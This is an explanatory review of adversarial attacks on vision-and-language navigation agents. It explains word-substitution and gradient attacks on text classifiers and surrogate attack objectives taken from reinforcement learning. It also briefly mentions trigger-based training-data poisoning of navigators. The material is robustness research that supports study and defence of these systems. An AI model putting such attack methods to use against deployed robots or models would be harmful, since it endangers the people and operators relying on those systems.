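# Adversarial attacks on instruction-following navigation agents, and how attack objectives are chosen without labels

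## What is an instruction-following navigation agent, and what counts as attacking one?

An instruction-following navigation agent, or navigator, is a program that follows written directions through a building or city, using camera images of its surroundings. Researchers call this task vision-and-language navigation (VLN). They mostly study it in simulators made from photographs of real rooms and streets, although some groups now run the same agents on physical robots. An adversarial attack on a navigator is a deliberate, usually small change to its input that makes it turn the wrong way or stop in the wrong place. The attacked navigator is called the victim.

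### One episode, step by step

Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, gave the task its standard form. Their opening example is an instruction to go upstairs, pass a piano, go through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway and wait by some moose antlers on the wall. The navigator receives this text and starts, without a map, in a house that was not in its training data.

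The simulator represents the house as a graph. Each node is a viewpoint, a spot where a camera took a full panorama, and viewpoints are on average 2.25 metres apart. An edge joins two viewpoints if a robot could travel between them, and a typical viewpoint has about four neighbours. The navigator can stand only at viewpoints and moves directly from one to a neighbouring one.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress*, describe what happens at each step in a recent navigator. The input is the panorama, cut into separate views, together with the neighbouring viewpoints and their directions. Each neighbour is a candidate action, and stopping is one more. A neural network scores every candidate against the instruction and the route so far, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. At the end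 of the hallway these might be 0.70 for the viewpoint on the right, 0.20 for the one on the left, 0.06 for going back and 0.04 for stopping. The navigator normally takes the most probable action, receives a new panorama and repeats the process until it selects stop or runs out of steps. (The first VLN agent had a cruder menu of six actions: turn left or right, tilt up or down, go forward, stop.)

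The list of candidates changes at every viewpoint, so a run produces a sequence of choices rather than a single class label. For training, each step does have a reference action, the move that the annotated correct path prescribes. Anderson and colleagues computed theirs as the next move on the shortest path from the agent's current position to the goal. This provides a reference action even after a wrong turn, but computing it requires the graph and the goal's location.

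A wrong turn affects later steps, because the next panorama shows a different room and the rest of the instruction may no longer match it. But an attacker who changes one action does not necessarily make the run fail. When Huang and colleagues forced random wrong actions on their navigator, which can return to places it saw earlier but did not choose, its success rate fell only from 76.4% to 75.5%.

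### The datasets

Anderson and colleagues released the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset with the task. It has 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words, for 7,189 paths through 90 real buildings. The paths are short, about 10 metres and four to six moves. Results usually refer to "val-unseen", a validation set of 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings not used in training. The test set's goal locations are secret, and a server does the scoring. Many attackers need the true goal, so they work on the validation sets.

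Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN) replaces the instruction with a conversation. One person searched a simulated building for a target and asked questions, and a partner who could see the best route answered them. In the accompanying task, Navigation from Dialog History (NDH), the agent receives the conversation so far and must move closer to the target. The guidance is often incomplete, so researchers give credit for partial progress.

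Touchdown and Map2Seq move the task outdoors, to street-view panoramas of Manhattan. Touchdown has roughly 9,000 instructions, written by people who had followed the route through the panoramas. Map2Seq's instructions were written from a map, so they rely on shops, parks and other landmarks that a map shows.

### How researchers score a run

Navigation error (NE) is the distance from where the navigator stops to the goal. Anderson and colleagues measured it along the graph. Some later work uses straight-line distance, which can make a stop on the wrong side of a wall look better than it is. Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the navigator stops within 3 metres of the goal, so passing the goal without stopping does not count.

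SR ignores how long the navigator wandered. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) introduced and recommended as the main measure, corrects for this:

$$\text{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\,S \times \min\left(1,\ \ell / p\right)\right]$$

The mean runs over all episodes. S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p is the length of the path the navigator took. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores lower if the navigator took a detour. Goal progress (GP), the usual measure on CVDN, is the starting distance to the goal minus the final distance, in metres.

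In two invented episodes, the navigator starts 10 metres from its goal. In episode A, it walks 12.5 metres and stops 2 metres from the goal. In episode B, it walks 8 metres and stops 6 metres away. A hypothetical attack shifts the stopping point in A by 1.5 metres and does not change B.

| | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Episode A: final distance to goal | 2 m | 3.5 m |
| Episode B: final distance to goal | 6 m | 6 m |
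| NE (mean) | 4 m | 4.75 m |
| SR | 50% | 0% |
| SPL | 0.40 | 0 |
| GP (mean) | 6 m | 5.25 m |

SR and SPL fall sharply even though the navigator ended up almost where it did before. Conversely, if an attack sent the already failing run in B to the far end of the building, SR would stay the same and only NE and GP would change. With viewpoints about 2 metres apart and a 3-metre threshold, stopping one viewpoint too early can turn a success into a failure. A fall in SR is therefore hard to interpret without also reporting a distance measure.

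Street-view studies use different names for their metrics. Shortest-path distance is navigation error (NE) measured along the street graph. Task completion is the share of runs that end at the goal or at a directly neighbouring panorama. Key-point accuracy is the share of correct decisions at the start, the intersections along the route and the stopping point. A route with three intersections has five key points, so a navigator that gets the first four right and then walks a block past the goal scores 80% on key-point accuracy and zero on task completion.

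### The usual victims, and how good navigators are now

Four navigators recur in the attack literature. EnvDrop (2019) is built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. It is named after its training method, which deletes the same visual features throughout a building so that the building resembles a new one. HAMT (2021) is a transformer that combines the instruction, the current view and the full history of earlier views and actions at every step. MapGPT uses a general-purpose model such as GPT-4V, which has had no navigation training and picks the next move after reasoning over the images and text in its prompt. VELMA also prompts a language model, but it navigates city streets and describes the visible landmarks in words so that a text-only model can choose the next move.

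The first R2R agent succeeded on 20.4% of test instructions, compared with 13.2% for random walking and 86.4% for people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, nearly closed the gap with people after training on about 20 million machine-written instructions. Their agent's success rate was 86% on val-unseen and 85% on the test set. In the same comparison, EnvDrop scored 52% on val-unseen and HAMT 66%. Newer navigators trained on less data score below the record. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reaches 78% on val-unseen, and the one from Huang and colleagues (October 2026) reaches 77%. Much of the evidence on attacks comes from agents 20 to 34 points behind the best, so it doesn't show whether a stronger navigator would break as easily.

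Navigators built on general language models vary much more in performance. *Learning to Retrieve Navigable Candidates for Efficient Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that adding a retrieval step raised one of them from 18% to 23% on val-unseen. Yet Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, measured an SPL of 61% for MapGPT running on Qwen3-VL, before any attack, on a sample of 165 instructions. SPL can never exceed success rate, so MapGPT's success rate on that sample was at least 61%.

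All these figures come from the graph world, where moves always work. When the navigator has to steer through continuous space, SR drops to around 60%. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for example, reaches 57.5% on the continuous version of R2R. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which maps an instruction and camera images directly to robot actions. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, ran several systems on a robot in ten real scenes, and one method fell from 61% in simulation to 22%. A system that splits the work between a route planner and a motion controller did better, at 51%. Even without an attacker, a navigator on a real robot may therefore fail half its runs or more, which matters when judging attacks that appear to do dramatic damage in simulation.

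### What an attacker can change, know and want

A navigation agent takes in words and images, and an attacker can interfere with them in three ways. The attacker can edit the instruction, for instance by replacing a word or adding characters at the end. The attacker can alter the scene, for instance by putting a printed patch on a cabinet or changing the texture of a chair, and the change then has to work from every angle and distance at which the camera might see it. Or the attacker can tamper with the camera image after capture by adding a faint pattern to each frame. In every case, an attack budget limits the change. For an instruction, the budget may be one word per step or a fixed number of characters. For images, it is commonly a cap on how much any pixel value may change. Attacks need a budget to be worth studying, because without one anyone can misdirect an agent by giving it directions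 to somewhere else.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each input number would affect the output. All other attackers are called black-box, but they can differ greatly in what they observe. Li and Jiang's black-box attacker can run the victim repeatedly and see the probability of every available action, along with the final NE and SPL, which can't be calculated without knowing the goal. Someone trying to mislead a stranger's delivery robot would see little besides where it went. Two black-box results are therefore comparable only if the attackers could observe the same things.

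In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any failure, while in a targeted attack they try to cause a specific behaviour, such as stopping at once or entering a particular room. Targeted attacks are generally harder, because most failures don't produce the chosen behaviour. They are also more worrying for anyone who runs a robot near people. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes a targeted attack that optimises the appearance of a 3D object in the scene so that a trained navigator does what the attacker wants when it sees the object.

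These attacks all happen at run time, after the model has been trained. Poisoning the training data is a separate threat, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger before deployment. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such an attack by manipulating the trajectories that one participant contributes to a shared training scheme.

Papers differ on when a run-time attack has succeeded. Wang and colleagues' survey formally defines success at a single step, where the attack changes the input and the navigator issues a different command from the one it should have issued. Li and Jiang consider the whole episode and count a success when the victim completes an instruction normally but fails it under attack. The second test is stricter, since a navigator can recover from a wrong move, and it is closer to what an operator would care about.

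Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked episodes that meet the study's own criterion. For whole episodes, this rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a victim completes 66 of 100 episodes without an attack and 33 with one, and still fails every episode it failed before. Li and Jiang count only the episodes that the victim would otherwise have completed, which gives an ASR of 50%. Counting failures among all 100 attacked episodes gives 67%, but 34 of those failures would have happened without the attack.

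## How do word-substitution attacks on text classifiers work?

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Unlike a navigator, it makes only one prediction per text. Each text in the test set has a label, the class that counts as correct. In a word-substitution attack, the attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms to change the classifier's prediction without changing how a human reader would classify the text. Researchers later adapted these attacks to navigation instructions.

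### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable part. One of these, the *goal function*, tests whether an edited text has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a class the attacker chose. The goal function also scores texts that have not yet succeeded, so the attacker can tell which edits bring the text closer to success. For an untargeted attack, the score improves as the probability of the correct class falls.

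The *transformation* is the set of allowed edits, such as replacing a word with a thesaurus synonym or swapping two neighbouring letters. *Constraints* rule out edited texts that differ too much from the original. They might cap the number of changed words, or require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the word it replaces.

The *search method* decides which edits to try and in what order. A 20-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has 11²⁰ possible versions, too many to test. A common shortcut is greedy search, which ranks the words by importance and edits them one at a time, without revisiting earlier edits.

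The parts are separate, so a researcher can replace one and keep the other three. Morris and colleagues point out that using TextFooler, an attack on classifiers, against a translation system would require only a new goal function. That function could, for example, reward edits that leave the new translation with no words in common with the original one. Attacking a navigator also requires a new goal function, because a whole run has no class probability to use.

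### PWWS, step by step

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. In this black-box attack, the attacker can submit any text and read the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

The candidate replacements come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by synonym. (*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still uses WordNet in much the same way.) For names of people, places and organisations, PWWS adds one more candidate, the most frequent name of the same type that does not appear in texts of the correct class. For example, a city in a sports report might be replaced by a city that appears only in business news. The attacker needs a collection of labelled texts to find such names.

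PWWS then measures two things for every word. The first is the word's saliency, the fall in the probability of the correct class when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. If x is the text, y its correct class and x̂ᵢ the text with word i masked in this way, the saliency is

$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

The second is the damage that the word's best synonym can do. PWWS tries each synonym in the original text, one at a time, and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct class most. With x*ᵢ for the text containing that synonym, the fall is

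$$\Delta P_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x^*_i)$$

A word can have high saliency but no harmful synonym, so PWWS combines the two measurements. It passes the saliencies through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplies each weight by the corresponding fall:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \times \Delta P_i$$

PWWS replaces the words one by one with their chosen synonyms, starting with the highest H, and checks the classifier's prediction after each replacement. It stops as soon as the predicted class changes. If the class hasn't changed by the end of the list, the attack has failed.

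Take an invented four-word review, "Clever plot, charming cast", which a classifier correctly calls positive with probability 0.92. For "clever", suppose WordNet offers "ingenious", which lowers the probability only to 0.89, and "cunning", which lowers it to 0.57. PWWS keeps "cunning". The same procedure for the other words gives this table, in which every probability is that of the positive class:

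| Word | Probability with word masked | Saliency | Softmax weight | Best synonym | Probability with synonym | Fall | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.275 | cunning | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.096 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.208 | scheme | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| charming | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.304 | bewitching | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.079 |
| cast | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.212 | troupe | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.017 |

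"Charming" has the highest saliency, but PWWS replaces "clever" first because the synonym for "clever" lowers the probability of the positive class more. The review then begins "Cunning plot", and the classifier still labels it positive, with probability 0.57. PWWS next replaces "charming", so the review reads "Cunning plot, bewitching cast". The positive probability falls to 0.41, the predicted class becomes negative, and the attack stops. Together, the two swaps lowered the probability by 0.51, less than the 0.61 total when each was measured separately. PWWS does not correct for such interactions because it chooses the synonyms and their order before making any edit.

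The softmax has a fairly weak effect here. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they lie between −1 and 1, and the largest weight is at most about 7.4 times the smallest. In the example, the largest weight is 1.5 times the smallest, while the largest fall is more than four times the smallest. The order therefore depends mostly on how large a fall the synonyms cause.

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on several neural networks. On IMDB film reviews, it cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. They also ran simpler attacks with the same synonym database. Choosing words and synonyms at random lowered accuracy to 45.4%. Choosing each synonym by its effect on the probability, but replacing words in the order they appeared, lowered accuracy to 10.0% and replaced 15.1% of the words. On this network, choosing the right synonyms therefore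 caused most of the drop in accuracy, and PWWS's ordering of the words mainly reduced the number of replacements. PWWS was less effective on news articles with four possible topics, where a similar network kept an accuracy of 56.7% after 16.8% of the words were replaced.

### What TextFooler and BERT-Attack change

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and tested it on BERT. BERT is a transformer that learned general English by guessing hidden words in a large body of text, and researchers then train it further for a particular task. TextFooler is also a black-box attack, and the attacker sees the model's predicted class and probabilities.

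TextFooler measures a word's importance by deleting it instead of masking it. If the deletion alone changes the predicted class, the importance score also includes the rise in the newly predicted class's probability. TextFooler finds candidate replacements with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words as points in space. These embeddings have been adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, and TextFooler takes up to 50 of each word's nearest neighbours as candidates. This can produce replacements that no thesaurus lists, but some of the neighbours are poor synonyms.

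TextFooler therefore adds constraints that PWWS lacks. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. The new sentence must also be similar to the previous version, which TextFooler checks by comparing vectors that a separate neural network produces for the two sentences. If any candidates change the predicted class, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none do, it picks the one that lowers the correct class's probability most and moves on to the next word. Unlike PWWS, it tests each candidate with the earlier replacements in place.

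Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the same greedy approach but used BERT to generate the replacements. Their attacker can see the classifier's logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. BERT-Attack ranks words by how far the correct class's logit falls when each one is masked. It then gives the complete sentence to a copy of BERT that still performs its original task of predicting words, and takes the most likely words at each position as candidates. Li and colleagues leave the word being replaced visible because, if they masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog".

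These candidates suit the surrounding sentence, which neither a thesaurus nor fixed embeddings can ensure. BERT-Attack also needs fewer queries (texts submitted to the victim). On IMDB reviews, it lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, averaging 454 queries per review and replacing 4.4% of words. TextFooler lowered the accuracy to 13.6%, with 1,134 queries and 6.1% of words replaced. But a word that suits the sentence may have a different meaning, and BERT often assigns an antonym as high a probability as a synonym. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers, but acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words.

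### How HotFlip uses gradients

Black-box attackers have to submit a new text for every replacement they want to test, but a white-box attacker can estimate the effect of all possible replacements at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for classifiers that read text character by character.

The method works with the classifier's loss J, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, containing a 1 for the character present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one entry to another. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry, so the estimated effect of the swap at position i is

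$$\text{estimated rise in } J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the derivative of the loss is 0.3 for b and −0.8 for a, the estimated rise in loss from replacing a with b is 1.1. HotFlip ranks this swap above any with a smaller estimate. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for every character at every position. Trying each swap separately in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes.

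The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a swap replaces a whole character. To find several edits that work together, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a number of promising partly edited texts and recalculates the gradients for each before adding another edit. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip made a four-topic news classifier misclassify more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 0.9 confidence. But HotFlip has to repeat its search for each new text, which *White-to-Black* (2019) addressed by training a separate model on HotFlip's edits.

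HotFlip can also rank word swaps if the vector has one entry per word in the vocabulary. Changing a letter rarely stops a reader from recognising a word, but swapping a whole word can easily change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (this measures how closely their directions match, with a maximum of 1). They also left very common words such as "the" unchanged. With one or two swaps per text, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

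### What later work found about the high success rates

TextFooler's similarity threshold was lower: Jin and colleagues gave it as 0.7, and two later evaluations used 0.5. In one of these evaluations, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of the text. The average answer was 3.28 on a five-point scale, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that they proposed. When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

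In the other evaluation, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher conclusion. They estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods, including PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, did not preserve meaning. They asked people to judge single replacements, then used the answers to calculate how often all the replacements in an attack would be acceptable. People accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements when they saw the surrounding words. At that rate, an attack with three replacements has about a 1.4% chance (0.24³) of containing only acceptable ones. The calculation wrongly treats the replacements as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes the attacks look better than they are.

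They also measured how many attacks on BERT still worked when each new word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the one it replaced:

| Attack success rate on BERT | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS, original constraints | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| PWWS, with minimum word similarity | 16.4% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack, original constraints | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BERT-Attack, with minimum word similarity | 20.7% | 49.5% |

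The original success rates therefore reflect loose constraints as much as weak classifiers. They are still informative, because an edit can change a review's meaning without turning it from positive to negative. When Jin and colleagues asked people to classify original reviews and TextFooler's versions, the answers agreed 92% of the time. Ren and colleagues' human readers classified 98% of one set of original IMDB reviews correctly and 93% of the PWWS versions, while the network's accuracy on the same texts fell from 99% to 22%. Many of the edits probably changed what the reviewer said, but the classifier was still wrong about whether the reviewer liked the film.

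### The three jobs of the label

All four attacks depend on the label, and they use it for three different purposes.

PWWS and TextFooler guide their search by the probability of the correct class, BERT-Attack by its logit, and HotFlip by the loss, which rises when that probability falls. In the worked example, the classifier still predicted "positive" after the first swap, but the fall in probability from 0.92 to 0.57 showed that the swap had helped. To measure how much this guidance matters when choosing which words to edit, Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's importance ranking with a random choice of words, keeping the share of edited words the same. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% with the random choice, compared with 11.5% with the ranking.

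The attacker also uses the label to decide when to stop searching. Once the predicted class differs from the label, the attack has succeeded, and further edits would only make the text less like the original. Checking this takes one query because the classifier gives its complete answer at once.

An attacker could track an attack's progress and decide when to stop without a human-made label. The attacks start from texts that the classifier gets right, so its original prediction matches the label. PWWS already stops when the new prediction differs from the original one, and an attacker could track the probability of the originally predicted class.

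The attack also needs a reference answer that a meaning-preserving edit should leave unchanged. A different prediction is a mistake only if the edited text still belongs to the original class. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) assumes this by defining the original and edited texts to have the same true label. Nobody relabels the edited text during the search, so the attacker relies on the constraints to keep the original label correct.

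Substituting a word sometimes changes the correct label, and a classifier that changes its prediction to match has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Jin and colleagues describe a subtler case from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From "a kid with red hat is running" it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is, so an attack that replaces "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct answer. Even a perfect synonym can change the label. In Morris and colleagues' example, the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, and replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label but not the meaning.

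## What can replace the class probability when the victim is a navigator?

Without a correct class, someone attacking a navigator must optimise another quantity in place of the class probability, called a surrogate objective. A step-level surrogate depends on the navigator's choice at single steps, while a trajectory-level surrogate depends on where the whole run goes or ends. Most known surrogates come from attacks on agents that play video games or control simulated bodies. These agents use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

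### Three meanings of "no label"

In one sense, "no label" means that an episode has no class, which is true for every navigator, however much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason for training its attacker by reinforcement learning, and calls the method unsupervised. But the attacker's reward depends on whether the victim stops near the true target, so the method still needs ground truth.

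"No label" can also mean that the attacker doesn't know the reference path or the goal, which is likely outside a research dataset.

Finally, the attacker may not be able to see the action probabilities. The navigator may compute them at every step, but its operator does not have to reveal them. If the attacker sees only the chosen move, an edit that almost changed the choice looks the same as one that had no effect.

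An attacker may not know the navigator's goal or may not see its probabilities, and either problem can occur without the other. Someone who has stolen a navigator's parameters can compute every probability without knowing where it is supposed to go. A customer who types instructions into a rented robot knows the goal but may not see any probabilities.

### Why a run is hard to score

The most natural score is the outcome, but it is known only at the end of the route and carries little information. Li and Jiang point out that success is all or nothing for each instruction, so an attacker can rarely use it to tell whether an edit has brought failure closer. Distance measures should be smoother, but R2R's routes are short and its viewpoints are far apart, so navigation error and SPL often jump between two values as well.

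Scoring each step separately gives faster feedback, but the navigator may recover from a wrong move. Several routes may also be acceptable. If two doors lead to the same kitchen, the annotated path uses only one, and a score based on the reference action counts the other as a mistake.

Earlier actions also determine what the navigator sees later. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) explains why an attacker therefore can't rely on images recorded from one normal run to find an instruction that produces wrong actions. Once the new instruction changes the first action, the robot sees different images, and the scores on the recorded ones no longer describe its behaviour. The attacker has to run the victim with each promising instruction and score that instruction on the images the victim then sees.

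Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that attackers must also choose when to attack. An episode with L steps has 2ᴸ possible choices of which steps to attack. A long video game has too many to search, but an R2R route with six moves has only 64.

### Using the agent's own choice as the label

In the formulas below, s is the agent's normal input at one step, including the instruction, and s̃ is the edited version. The agent's policy π assigns probability π(a | s) to each action a.

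Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the agent's own preferred action as if it were the correct class. If a* is the action with the highest probability before the attack, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\log \pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

This loss grows as the agent becomes less likely to take a*, the action it would otherwise have taken. The action a* is called a pseudo-label because it comes from the model itself. Using it assumes that the agent already performs its task well, as Huang and colleagues state.

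They tested the method on four Atari games, with agents trained by three algorithms. One of these, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the future reward from each action and always picks the action with the highest estimate. This fixed choice provides almost no gradient, so they converted the estimates into probabilities with a softmax before computing the attack. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image can't store a change that small, because its brightness levels are about 0.004 apart, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software.

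The method also works when the attacker can't see the victim's probabilities. Huang and colleagues trained a second agent on the same game, computed the perturbation on that agent and applied it to the victim. This did less damage than an attack with full access, and less still when they trained the second agent with a different algorithm from the victim's.

Assuming that the victim performs well is riskier when the victim is a navigator. EnvDrop fails nearly half its episodes on val-unseen. In those episodes, at least one of its preferred actions may be wrong, and an attack that pushes it away from that action could help it. An attacker could choose only episodes that the navigator normally completes, but identifying them requires knowing the goals.

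### Measuring how far the choices shift

A pseudo-label uses only the preferred action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, compare all the probabilities before and after the edit. They study a setting they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker changes what the agent observes and leaves the world itself alone. Their maximal action difference attack looks for the allowed edit with the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

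$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})}$$

This objective is zero if the edit changes nothing, and largest when the edit makes the agent's usual actions very unlikely. The gradient is also zero at the unedited input, so a gradient-based attacker has to start from a slightly randomised input. For an agent that outputs continuous movements, such as joint forces, the objective reduces to a scaled squared distance between the usual movement and the new one.

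The 2020 paper also proves a link between such shifts and lost reward. Write V for the total reward the agent can expect from a given state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The most that the strongest attack can take from V in any state is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \times D_{\max}$$

Here R_max is the size of the largest single reward. D_max is the largest change the attacker can cause in the action probabilities, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes).

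The theorem guarantees that small shifts do limited damage, which helps a defender, but it does not establish what an attacker would want to know, that a large shift does great damage. The guarantee is also weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 19,800 R_max, while no attack could lower the agent's return by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore uninformative once an attacker can shift the probabilities by more than about 1%.

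### Estimating what a wrong action costs

Some wrong actions matter more than others. A value function, or critic, estimates this. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual. The attacker searches for the edit that minimises

$$Q\big(s, \pi(\tilde{s})\big)$$

where π(s̃) is the action the agent takes after the edit. The critic must judge that action in the true situation s, because the edit has not changed the world. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier version of this attack evaluated the critic on the altered observation instead, and that the corrected version works better.

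Many agents have a critic left over from training, but it can be a poor guide. It may be inaccurate, and some training methods produce a critic that rates only situations, not the actions available in them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a new critic, in an attack they call Robust Sarsa. They watch the victim's runs and minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a}\,\text{near}\,a_i} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

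The first sum pushes each estimate toward the reward rᵢ that followed plus the estimate for the next step. The second, weighted by λ, penalises sharp changes in the estimate between nearly identical actions, since these would send the attacker in useless directions. The attacker needs to know the goal to train the critic, because the critic learns from rewards and a navigator's reward usually depends on its distance from the goal.

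### Training an attacker on the negated reward

The attacker can also skip the estimate and optimise the outcome itself. If rₜ is the victim's reward at step t, the attacker learns a strategy for editing the input that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

while keeping every edit within the budget. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use a learned model of their surroundings, still writes the objective in this form.

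Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem. If the victim no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the edit to the victim's input, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The best strategy in this new environment is the strongest possible attack on the victim. The attacker needs the victim's rewards and many practice runs, but not gradients or probabilities. The proof assumes that the victim responds only to its current input. Many navigators remember earlier views, so the attacker's state would have to include that memory.

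In one small demonstration, an agent crosses a grid towards a target while avoiding traps. The agent follows a perfect lookup table, with no neural network, and the attacker can shift its observed position by one cell. The learned attacker repeatedly sends it into a trap. The agent is vulnerable because its plan relies on accurate observations, so a better network would not fix the problem.

An attacker who can't see the reward may still recognise failure. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the attacker's reward from a weighted list of ways victims fail. A comparable list for a navigator might include walking in circles or using up all its steps, which an observer can recognise without knowing the goal, but it would miss a navigator that stops in the wrong room.

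### Steering towards a chosen behaviour

In a targeted attack, the attacker knows what the agent should do instead, and can measure how closely it complies. If u* gives the desired action in each situation and u gives the victim's action under attack, the mismatch at step k is

$$\epsilon_k = \lVert u(s_k) - u^*(s_k) \rVert$$

Here sₖ is the situation that the attacked run actually reaches. Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who obtain the desired actions by giving the same victim the attacker's instruction, connect these mismatches to the final result. For a run of K steps, numbered from 0, let d be the distance between the robot's final state and the one the attacker wanted. They show that

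$$d \le \beta\left(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\epsilon_0\right)$$

Here β measures how much a change in action moves the robot, and α measures how much an existing gap can grow in one step. With α = 1.2 and ten steps, a mismatch at the first step counts about five times as much as the same mismatch at the last. The proof requires small differences in action to have limited effects, a condition that suits a robot arm better than a navigator that jumps between viewpoints.

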